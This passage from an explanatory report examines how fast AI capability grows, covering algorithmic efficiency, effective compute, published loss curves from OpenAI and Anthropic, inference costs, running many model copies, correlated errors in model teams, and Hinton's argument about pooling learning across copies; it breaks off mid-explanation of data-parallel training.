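Most of these studies also don't cover the stages after pretraining, because almost nobody outside AI companies knows how much computation those stages use. The gains there may be large, since early reasoning models matched older models on some science and mathematics tests with roughly a tenth of the training computation.

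One comparison offers some evidence that algorithms are improving quickly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, although the two took about the same amount of computation to train. Epoch AI estimates from this that efficiency grew two- to fivefold a year. The evidence doesn't allow a much more precise estimate than "severalfold a year."

### Gains that grow with scale

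If algorithms became ten times more efficient every year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Yet the two networks have similar designs, and it's hard to see where a factor of a million could have come from. Part of the answer may be that some methods help large models far more than small ones.

Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training old and new designs at a range of sizes. The old design was the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. The new one was a modern version of the Transformer, a 2017 design in which each token can draw directly on all the earlier ones. The Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation, from 6.3 times the LSTM's efficiency at 10^15 operations to 26 times at 3 × 10^16.

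At 10^23 operations, the extrapolated total gain is more than 20,000-fold. Nearly all of it comes from the switch to the Transformer and from Chinchilla scaling, which both matter more in larger models. Five smaller changes, including a better way to encode word order, together gave less than a 1.5-fold gain.

Yearly estimates of efficiency gains can therefore include gains that come only from building bigger models. Suppose developers had adopted the Transformer in 2018, when it was ten times as efficient as the LSTM at the sizes they could afford. If they then only built bigger models, the Transformer's advantage might have grown to a hundredfold by 2025. The usual fit would show a tenfold efficiency gain over those seven years, or 39% a year, although nobody had improved the algorithm.

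The largest experiment used only 10^18 operations, so the figure for 10^23 depends on a straight line holding over another factor of 100,000. Gundlach and colleagues' rate for models of that size is only 2.2-fold a year, well below several of the estimates in the table. But if they are even roughly right, computing hardware and algorithmic efficiency are not independent, so a developer that stopped scaling up would also lose part of its efficiency growth.

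### Better methods or better data

The training text has changed more than the networks. GPT-2 learned from web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to. Developers now filter out most of the web, choose the mix of subjects, pay experts to write examples and have strong models write more. Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, argues that most so-called algorithmic progress is progress in data.

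Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested the effects of data and training recipes separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published training recipe and one public collection of text, then trained small models on many combinations of the two. They compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because comparing losses would have been unfair when the models had learned from different text. At 10^19 operations, better data had cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7.

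If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. A different comparison gives almost the same rate. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and in 2026 Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, a 600-fold saving. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes about 6-fold of that to cheaper hardware, which leaves 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year. The post's rough guess is that better data contributed 8-fold, better learning methods 5-fold and better use of the chips 2.5-fold.

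Both comparisons used tiny models by current standards. Patel and Han's largest budget was a ten-millionth of 10^26 operations, so they would have missed gains that appear only at scale. The period they studied also starts after the switch to the Transformer. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice questions, and modern text collections prepare models unusually well for these because they are full of educational material.

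Distillation makes algorithmic progress even harder to measure. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of Google's BERT model with 3% of the training computation, but it depended on BERT, whose own training isn't counted in the 3%. A developer can't reach new levels of ability with so little computation unless it has a stronger model to learn from, so distillation helps followers more than leaders. Distillation doesn't fully explain the measured gains, though, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast progress.

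Who benefits from the gain depends on whether it comes from data or algorithms. A change to a network fits in a few lines of code, and rivals can copy it once they know of it. A private collection of expert-written problems is harder to copy, and a company with little money can't commission one.

Small teams can still sometimes make a lot of progress with better methods. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a model that matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the computation, at a cost of around $500,000.

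### The combined growth rate

Genewein and colleagues multiply the three factors. Computation per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25.

They round this down to tenfold growth in effective compute a year. At that rate, effective compute would grow 1,000-fold in three years and ten-billion-fold in ten. They call the figure conservative because most published estimates are higher.

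Errors in the three factors multiply as well. For illustration, suppose the chip figure could be wrong by a factor of 1.1 in either direction, the spending figure by 1.5 and the algorithm figure by 2.5. If the errors are independent, their logarithms combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

√(0.10² + 0.41² + 0.92²) ≈ 1.0,

which corresponds to a factor of about 2.7. The yearly growth rate could then be anywhere from about 4 to about 30. Over five years, the central figure gives growth of 180,000-fold, the low one about 1,300-fold and the high one about 24 million-fold. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the algorithms, so a better estimate of chip prices would hardly help.

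The factors can also overlap, so the same gain may be counted twice. When a company buys more chips, the links between them often become a bottleneck, and the share of the chips' peak speed that the company uses might fall from 60% to 40%. If its engineers get the share back to 60%, they may record a multiplier of 1.5. But that gain is already included if all the new chips were counted at 60%. Four-bit arithmetic causes the same problem, since both the chip designers and the researchers who made it work can take credit for the speed.

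*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that Amodei's 2025 guess of a fourfold gain a year may involve double counting of this kind. Over seven years, that rate would multiply efficiency by about 16,000. The post finds perhaps a tenfold gain from better network designs and training methods since 2018, excluding the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling. Its author, who has never trained a large model, is uneasy about correcting someone who has. Amodei also said that progress had sped up, so he may not have meant the rate to apply to all seven years.

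Spending is the factor most likely to slow first, for the reasons in the previous section. If spending stayed flat, the other two factors would still give 4.5-fold growth a year, or less if some of the efficiency gains depend on ever larger training runs.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss records

Until late 2026, outsiders had to infer the leading companies' pretraining progress from finished products. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of its progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from training it to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of data, and that progress on this task is the best guide to where AI is going. He published the record to support shared limits on development, even though it shows competitors where OpenAI stands.

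The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to produce major results in mathematics about 0.76. Perplexity therefore fell from 2.7 to 2.5 and then to 2.1.

The loss of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, as Mowshowitz notes in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The loss then began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3.

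For METR's analysis, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. METR now puts the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

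Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December, in the Kaplan article cited earlier. The company's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

### Why the acceleration was a surprise

Scaling laws lead one to expect the opposite. Suppose the reducible part of the loss, the part above the floor that no model can get below, is proportional to computation to the power −0.05. This exponent is only illustrative, and DeepMind's fit gave a steeper one of about −0.15. A 10% cut in the reducible loss then needs

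(1 / 0.9)^(1/0.05) = (1 / 0.9)^20 ≈ 8.2

times the computation. The next 10% needs another 8.2 times, or 68 times the original amount. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the reducible loss falls by the same percentage every year. The steps get smaller and the curve flattens.

The same law can convert METR's two slopes into growth rates for effective compute. At a loss of 0.9 and with a floor of zero, the earlier fall of 0.022 a year corresponds to about 1.6-fold growth a year, and the later fall of 0.156 a year to about 32-fold. The earlier rate is far below the tenfold growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, and the later rate is well above it.

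So the slow years need explaining as much as the fast one, and *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong thread, offers a mundane explanation for both. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of chips grew. Around March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together. Another five or six months would have been enough for one or two larger training runs, which outsiders think take three to four months each. On this account, the line is steep because OpenAI was putting accumulated improvements and chips to use, and it will not stay steep.

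Hardware probably contributed to the backlog. Very large models are slow and expensive to serve unless many chips can share their memory closely, and OpenAI had few such systems until 2026. Reinforcement learning also produced much larger gains for the same computation in 2024 and 2025, so the company had less reason to fix its pretraining.

Anthropic's curve partly fits this explanation. It had no long flat stretch, and it later accelerated less than OpenAI's. But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's curve accelerated at all. AI systems that help with research could have sped up both companies, a possibility that a later section examines.

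Some of OpenAI's break might come from how it measured loss. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and a model that predicts the code equally well gets a loss about 5% higher. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale. It is not clear whether OpenAI corrected for this. If it didn't, the early years would look flatter than they were and the break sharper. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artefact, and OpenAI says its test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts this explains the break.

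OpenAI may also have put more code into its training data in 2026, which would have lowered its loss on code in particular. Raschka mentions the share of code as an example of the unglamorous choices behind better pretraining, and would like to see the same chart with training computation along the bottom. A few more figures would go a long way towards settling the question:

| Possible cause | Figures that would test it |
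|---|---|
| Larger training runs | Training computation for each of the 13 models |
| A backlog of older improvements | The date of each main improvement and its multiplier in small tests |
| More or better code in the training data | Loss on other kinds of text, such as novels or medical papers |
| A change in measurement | Loss per character, on a larger sample |
| Research sped up by AI | A record of which improvements AI systems found |

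It would help most to know how much computation OpenAI used to train its newest model. Using 30 times as much as for GPT-5.2 would explain the fall in loss without any new algorithm, while using only twice as much would mean that something else had improved enormously.

Two broader measures of ability, Epoch AI's capability index and METR's own index, also show no break at that time. In a short note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that this is because models differ in how well they use a long answer as well as in how well they predict the next token. In their account, OpenAI's reasoning models had become much better at using long answers while their loss hardly changed, so the indexes were already climbing steadily and kept climbing when pretraining became the main source of progress. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and it fits the comparison of GPT-4o with o3, which have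 nearly the same loss but very different scores.

Pachocki expects further large changes in ability when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. The forecast is bold because it is based on a chart of loss, which has no agreed link to any particular skill. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

### Whether the gains can run out

Some kinds of improvement have an obvious limit. For example, a company can't run its chips faster than their peak speed. Engineers might make a careless first version of a training program 20 times faster, but they can't repeat that every two years. Much of this work only keeps pace with the hardware, because each new generation of chips needs its own tuning.

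Other limits, such as how little data a model can learn from, are harder to determine. A child learns to speak from tens of millions of words, while a leading model trains on more than ten trillion tokens. This suggests that models could learn from far less data, though evolution gave the child's brain a head start.

The room for savings in computation may be smaller. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) concludes that 10^15 operations a second is more likely than not to be enough, and finds anything from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible. At 10^15 operations a second, a brain would perform about 6 × 10^23 operations in twenty years, 160 times fewer than a training run of 10^26. If efficiency tripled every year, developers would gain a factor of 160 in under five years. Across Carlsmith's range, the factor runs from less than 2 to 16,000,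 and nothing suggests that the brain is the most efficient learner possible. A model also covers far more subjects than one person does.

Nobody knows how far the loss still is from its floor. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the unknown floor among the problems that Pachocki himself sees in the measure. The floor also strongly affects the calculation above. If it were 0.5 instead of zero, METR's two slopes would correspond to effective compute growing 3-fold and then about 2,400-fold a year. The second figure is hard to believe, which is a reason to suspect that the floor is lower than 0.5, that the exponent is steeper, or that the training data became more similar to the test data.

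So far, researchers show no sign of running out of ideas. They keep finding small efficiency gains, and Chinchilla scaling was a large one that experts had overlooked for two years. But more people and computing power have gone into the search every year, so new ideas could be getting harder to find even though progress is steady.

Testing ideas also takes computation. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many changes look good in small models and then fail in large ones. Other changes, such as training a model to reason, would probably have looked useless in a model as small as GPT-2. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers could still test ideas at the sizes they had already reached, but they couldn't discover which methods work only in larger models.

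## Copying a trained system and running it faster

Raising and educating a human expert takes more than twenty years and produces one expert. Training a leading model costs far more than educating a person, but the developer can then run as many copies as the available chips allow. Even if training stopped producing better models, developers could keep adding copies and speeding them up.

### The advantages of software

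Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) lists what a mind that runs on a computer could do that a human mind can't. Such minds were hypothetical at the time, and many of the examples concern "uploads", or digital copies of human brains. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists ten advantages, and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints that list. Genewein and colleagues give a more recent one. Some of these advantages now exist, at least in part.

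| Advantage | Already true of today's models | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | Providers load the same weights onto thousands of chips, and users can copy an agent's whole working history | Copying a system that has spent years learning one job |
| Pausing and restoring | Users can stop an agent, save its history and resume it, or start several attempts from the same point | Suspending a system for decades, for example on a space probe |
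| Working memory | Leading models can take hundreds of thousands of tokens into account at once | Grasping relationships too complex for any person |
| Input and output | Models read several books in seconds | Exchanging internal states directly instead of writing messages |
| Serial speed | Models write many times faster than people | Doing all kinds of thinking thousands of times faster than people |
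| Better hardware | Developers move a model to newer chips or to another maker's chips | Spreading one mind across very different machines and moving parts of it as it runs |
| Editing | Developers can retrain a model to change its behaviour | A system that understands itself well enough to redesign its own workings |
| Shared goals | Copies have identical weights | Huge groups of copies that cooperate without conflict |

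All three lists also include the pooling of what copies learn, which the next section covers.

A person can hold only about four or five items in working memory. Models can already hold far more, but they often miss a detail in a very long text that they would catch in a short one. Pausing a model and restoring an earlier state helps with this. Sotala describes a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman to save an upload while it is rested and return to the saved version whenever the working copy gets tired. Language models don't get tired, but their work tends to get worse as their history grows, so users often start a fresh copy with a short summary of the old one's work.

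Sotala also notes that copying and speed depend mainly on hardware, while most of the other advantages depend on how easy a mind is to understand and modify. Neural networks are easy to copy and hard to understand, which is probably why the hardware advantages came first. However, Genewein and colleagues point out that analog computation, which works with continuous physical quantities, could in principle use less energy than digital computation.

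### How many copies the training hardware can run

The number of copies a developer could run on the chips that trained a model can be estimated from the speed of those chips. Suppose the model uses 10^11 weights for each token and trained on 10^13 tokens. At six operations per weight per token, training took 6 × 10^24 operations. If it lasted 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the chips did about 7 × 10^17 operations a second.

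Running the model takes only two operations per weight per token, because the weights no longer need adjusting. Each new token therefore costs 2 × 10^11 operations, and the same hardware could generate

7 × 10^17 / (2 × 10^11) = 3.5 million tokens a second.

If each copy writes 50 tokens a second, that is enough for about 70,000 copies.

If a model trains on D tokens in T seconds, the same hardware can then generate 3D/T tokens a second, however many weights the model has. A larger model takes more computation to run, but it also needed more hardware to train in the same time. If training took 100 days, the copies could write three times as much text in another 100 days as the model learned from.

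Chips work less efficiently when they generate text than they do in training, and the calculation doesn't account for this. In training, a chip can process thousands of tokens each time it loads a set of weights from memory, but in generation it has to serve hundreds of users at once to run at full capacity.

Long histories make this harder because the chip stores intermediate results for every token an agent has read or written, and in the usual design it rereads them all to produce the next token. DeepSeek-V3 stores about 70 kilobytes per token, so an agent with a history of 100,000 tokens takes up 7 gigabytes. Nvidia's B300 can read 8 × 10^12 bytes a second, which would limit it to about 1,100 tokens a second for all such agents combined, even if loading the weights took no time. Its arithmetic units could handle more than 60,000 tokens a second for a model with 10^11 active weights. Newer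 designs narrow this gap by compressing the stored results or reading only some of them.

Agents also read a lot of files, web pages and program output, and processing this text takes computation. Demand varies over the day, so providers need spare chips for the busiest hours.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, instead used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many chips manufacturers could build. They multiplied this by the number of agents each chip can run at once and estimated that the chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. Working day and night, these agents would work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has around 100 million knowledge workers. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, they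 estimated about 1.9 billion agents.

The simple method gives a much higher number, about 1.5 billion copies, for the chips that Nvidia expects to ship in 2026 alone, running at a third of their peak 8-bit speed. The method is therefore probably too optimistic by a factor of ten or more, although the most capable models may also use more than 10^11 weights per token. With a tenfold correction, the training hardware in the example could still run 7,000 copies. A large developer also has many more chips than it needs for one training run of that size.

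There may not be enough paying customers for so many agents. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the projected computing power served customers at current prices, those customers would have to spend $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Sotala cites the economist Robin Hanson's argument that owners would keep adding copies until the last one earned only the cost of its hardware. If some copies have no paying customers, developers can use them for their own research, which a later section covers.

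### The price of a fixed level of performance

As running a trained system gets cheaper, a given budget can buy more copies. Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The estimate is based on the lowest cost of reaching given scores at different dates on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Neither DNA sequencing nor batteries ever got cheaper this quickly, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026).

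*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives an example of how fast prices can fall. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at PhD level, for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, a fall of about 725-fold. This is far from typical, since the average rate of decline would give only about a 40-fold fall over the same period.

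Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) attributes the falling costs to several changes. Distillation lets small models imitate the reasoning of large ones, better serving software gets more tokens out of each chip, and new chips do more computation per dollar. Newer models also use fewer tokens to reason. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million to match that score in December. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

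These rates probably overstate the fall in the cost of useful work. Epoch AI notes that distilled models do unusually well on benchmarks but seem more brittle elsewhere. Models below a certain size may also be unable to become good general agents, however well developers train them. Stronger competition among providers can also lower prices without any saving in computation. Genewein and colleagues therefore use a more cautious estimate, that better chips and algorithms cut the underlying cost of computation to a quarter each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1,000 in ten years.

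Average prices across the market have fallen more slowly. For *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers. Tracking each model's price over time, as statistical agencies do for software, shows a fall of about 10% a year over 2025 and 2026. After adjusting for model quality, prices roughly halved each year. But the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens, which offset the lower price per token. The quality-adjusted estimate is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. When Zhu left out those whose questions might have leaked into training data, the estimated rate changed by two-thirds, even though the ranking of the models barely changed.

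Roodman and Zhu measure different things. A buyer who is satisfied with last year's ability can get it much more cheaply this year, but many buyers switch to a better model that writes longer answers, and their bills don't fall. Roodman's measure is the relevant one for estimating how many copies can run at a fixed level of ability, with some allowance for the weaknesses of benchmarks.

### Faster thinking

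Ten copies of a trained system can work on ten problems at once, but solving one problem ten times sooner may require each copy to run faster. With a fixed number of chips, running each copy faster means running fewer copies.

A language model writes one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For each token, the chips have to read all the active weights from memory. At 4 bits each, 10^11 weights take up 50 gigabytes, and a B300 can read that much about 160 times a second, so a single chip can't write one answer faster than about 160 tokens a second this way. Eight chips could each read an eighth of the weights, which would raise the limit to nearly 1,300, but they have to exchange results after every layer of the network, and each exchange adds a delay.

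Speculative decoding is one way around the limit. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If they match what the large model would have written, it produces several tokens while reading its weights only once. If a token doesn't match, the large model discards the draft from that token on and continues from there.

Another way is to build chips with much faster memory. Cerebras makes chips the size of a dinner plate that keep weights in memory on the chip. In November 2024 it ran Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, at 969 tokens a second for a single user. Smaller models run faster, and in 2025 the company served OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at about 3,000 tokens a second. Ordinary services typically generate 50 to 100. They could often go faster with fewer users per chip, but much of the chip's arithmetic capacity would then sit idle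 and each token would cost more.

Writers often support much larger claims about speed by comparing neurons with chips, but we can infer little from this comparison about how fast a machine can think. In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom correctly gives a peak rate of about 200 signals a second for neurons and about two billion cycles a second for a microprocessor, a ten-million-fold difference. Signals travel along nerve fibres at up to 120 metres a second, while light travels between processors at 300 million metres a second.

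A model that writes 50 tokens a second takes 20 milliseconds per token. In that time, a two-gigahertz chip goes through 40 million cycles and a neuron can fire about four times, a ten-million-fold difference. But the model is only about 15 times faster than a person speaking at a normal 150 words a minute, or about three tokens a second. Most of the chip's advantage disappears because the brain has tens of billions of neurons working at once, while a chip has to reuse the same circuits and wait for data from memory. The factor of 15 is itself a poor measure of thinking speed, since people think about many things without putting them into words and a model may need thousands of tokens for a problem that an expert solves at a glance.

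Bostrom stresses that the brain makes up for slow parts by using many of them. It can't do much more than a hundred steps in sequence in under a second, so fast circuits help most with tasks that need long chains of simple steps, such as arithmetic. A model can already use such circuits by writing a program and running it. Fast signals also allow larger machines. Two parts of a brain can exchange signals within 10 milliseconds only if they are less than about 60 centimetres apart, while light could make the round trip between computers 1,500 kilometres apart in the same time.

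Faster writing doesn't speed up a whole job by the same factor. According to Amdahl's law, which Sotala discusses, speeding up a fraction f of a job by a factor n makes the whole job

1 / ((1 − f) + f / n)

times faster. Suppose an agent spends 80% of its time writing and 20% waiting for programs to run. If it writes ten times faster, it finishes the job only 3.6 times sooner, and even infinitely fast writing would make it only five times as fast. Agents can write much faster than people, but METR finds that they usually finish tasks only several times faster.

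Even small gains in speed can matter in competition. Sotala points out that a mind that runs 10% faster gets more than an extra month of thinking each year.

### Many attempts and shared mistakes

Copies are most useful for problems whose answers a computer can check, because then only one of many attempts has to succeed. Copies also help when there are many separate problems, such as the roughly 4,000 that OpenAI gave its mathematics model.

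A team that can't reliably check its answers has to combine them by averaging or voting. This removes only the mistakes that differ between members, as with the chess players whose games the small models imitated. Copies of one model share most of their mistakes, so most of them remain.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much of their error copies of the same model share. They gave 15 open models (3 to 72 billion weights) 529 questions asking for rough estimates of quantities, and collected 2.5 million answers. Copies of the same model answered in teams of 2 to 30. They split each error into a part common to all of a model's answers to that question and a part that varied from one answer to the next. The common part accounted for about 91% of the variation in errors.

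If ρ is that share, a team of N copies is worth

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent estimators. With N = 30 and ρ = 0.906, this comes to 1.1. Even a million copies would be worth no more than that, because the formula levels off at 1/ρ. In the experiment, teams of thirty reduced the error of a single copy by a median of 1.7%. If the answers to each question had scattered evenly around the truth, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

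The copies did not influence each other's first answers, which scattered around the same wrong value. Three rounds of discussion reduced disagreement within teams by 93% but left the shared error unchanged, so agreement was a misleading sign of accuracy. Mixed teams of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of those models, but no mixed team did better than its best model.

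These were small models making guesses without tools, so the result may not carry over to a team of leading agents that can look things up. But shared errors also affect other kinds of questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark study, tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a checker that always recognized the right answer could have raised the majority vote's score by 14 points.

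Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate models were, the more their errors overlapped. Models from the same developer or with the same underlying design also shared more errors.

### Dividing one job among several agents

Agents can also take different parts of a job. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and a program merged their results. In the second, a lead agent assigned the work and checked it. In the third, the agents discussed the task among themselves. The fourth combined a lead agent with discussion. The study tested nine models on six sets of tasks, for 260 combinations in all, and gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget.

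| Task | Change in score compared with a single agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% to +9% |
| Office work | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

Financial analysis divides well because one agent can read regulatory filings while another follows the news, without either waiting for the other. With a lead agent in charge, the average score rose from 35% to 63%. The Minecraft tasks require crafting an object in steps that each depend on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and finish in three turns. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, then used much of its budget on messages about it.

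Teams also tended to do worse than single agents on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because there was less to gain and the agents still had to coordinate. Teams may still be useful as models improve, because users will also give better models harder tasks.

Messages used up a large part of the budget. Compared with a single agent, the overhead was 58% for agents working separately, 285% for teams with a lead agent, and 515% for teams that combined a lead agent with discussion. But agents working separately had nobody to catch their mistakes, and they scored 17.2 on a measure of the extra work that errors caused, compared with 4.4 for teams with a lead agent. The difference in failed tasks was much smaller, with teams failing about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many as single agents.

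Kim and colleagues used these results to build a statistical model that picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations not used to build it. But the model explained only about 37% of the variation in scores, and the tests of software and command-line work used just 20 tasks each.

Because the budgets are equal, the test fairly compares ways to organise a fixed amount of computation. But copying a system usually adds computation, and a team that does worse on an equal budget might do better if each member had a full budget of its own. In 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent sends out several others to search in parallel. It beat a single agent by 90% on the company's own test, but used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on the value of the answer. A team may also finish sooner, which the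 scores don't measure.

Fred Brooks described the same difficulty in human teams in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), a book about managing software projects. If everyone has to talk to everyone else, a team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten people make 45 pairs, and a thousand make almost half a million. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern in teams of software agents. Adding agents at first reduced the tokens each one used, but beyond a certain team size the savings shrank while total token use kept rising.

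A lead agent, or several layers of lead agents, avoids most of these conversations but has to compress what each agent knows into short messages. Some jobs need little communication. When programmers translate existing software into another language, for example, the old code determines how the parts fit together, and tests can check each translated part. Genewein and colleagues cite Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, whose code of about 500,000 lines was ported by AI in less than two weeks.

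### What a very large team could achieve

Genewein and colleagues count a system as superintelligent if it outperforms tens of thousands of coordinated experts. If a model matched a typical expert in every field, the 70,000 copies in the earlier example would be as numerous as such a group, and each copy would know more subjects than any of the human experts. But the copies would be less varied. Scientists who trained in different places notice different things, whereas if one copy misses a flaw, most of the others probably will too. Giving the copies different instructions and tools would help somewhat, as would using models from several developers.

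On the other hand, copies might cooperate better than people. Sotala notes that human organisations become less efficient as they grow, and that small groups within them can replace the organisation's goals with their own. People also have a reason to leave the work to others when everyone shares the benefit. Bostrom's "copy clan", a group of near-identical programs with a common goal, would avoid these conflicts. But identical weights don't guarantee a common goal, since each copy acts on its own instructions and sees only part of the job. The experiments described here used teams far too small to show how well thousands of copies would cooperate over months.

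Amdahl's law also applies to large teams, with f as the share of the work that the copies can divide and n as the number of copies. If 5% of a project has to happen in sequence, 70,000 copies can finish it at most 20 times as fast as one copy, even if coordination takes no time and the copies share no errors. Making each copy think ten times faster would raise that limit to 200 if the 5% consisted of thinking, but would leave it at 20 if the 5% consisted of waiting for a crop to grow.

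## Learning shared between copies

Copies of a model start with identical knowledge, but what each learns on the job normally stays with that copy. If they could pool what they learn, a thousand copies could gain a thousand years of experience in one year. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks the ability to pool learning makes digital intelligence superior to human intelligence.

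### Hinton's argument

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) points out that different computers can run exactly the same network, so a given weight does the same job in every copy. One copy can read chemistry textbooks while another reads court rulings, and each computes how its weights should change. Both then apply the average of the changes, so each learns from both sets of texts after reading only one.

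People can't share learning this way because every brain is wired differently. A list of all the connection strengths in a chemist's brain would be useless to a lawyer, even if someone could measure them. The chemist has to put her knowledge into words, and the lawyer's brain has to find its own way of storing what they mean. Hinton calls this kind of education slow and painful.

In a podcast interview, Hinton estimated that a sentence carries about 100 bits and that people exchange about 10 bits a second (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). Copies of a model exchange trillions of bits a second, which he said makes them billions of times better than people at sharing information. But the abstract of his *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol that month gives the figure as "millions of times".

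### Checking the comparison

If a model has a trillion weights and each change takes up 16 bits, a full update contains

10^12 × 16 = 1.6 × 10^13 bits.

That is as many bits as 160 billion of Hinton's sentences, and a person speaking at 10 bits a second would need about 50,000 years to say them. Chips in the same data centre can exchange that much in seconds. A link of 5 gigabits a second between two cities would take almost an hour, which is still 500 million times faster than speech. The advantage over speech can therefore be a factor of millions or billions, depending on the link.

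Updates can also be much smaller. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated training over long-distance fibre and found that a tiny network needed about 5 bits per weight, while a small language model early in its training needed only 1. In 2026 Hinton spoke of a trillion connections exchanging about a trillion bits, according to CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*.

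A more serious problem with the comparison is that most of the bits in an update aren't new knowledge. If a copy has read a million tokens since the last exchange, everything new in its update comes from that text, which is only about 32 million bits. Sending the text itself would take 500,000 times fewer bits than sending the update. A person could read the text aloud in three and a half days.

Copies send the much larger update instead of the text because it saves computation. If a thousand copies exchanged their texts, each would have to study all thousand, but when they average their updates, each studies only its own text. Hinton's figures therefore greatly overstate how much knowledge passes between copies, but copies still have an advantage over people. A thousand people who had each read a different text of that length would need almost ten years of nonstop reading aloud to share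 them all, and the listeners would forget most of what they heard.

### Averaging during training

Large training runs already work this way. In ordinary data-parallel training, all the copies begin each step with the same weights, and each gets a different batch of text. Each copy then calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the change its batch calls for in every weight. The M copies average their gradients and all make the same change:

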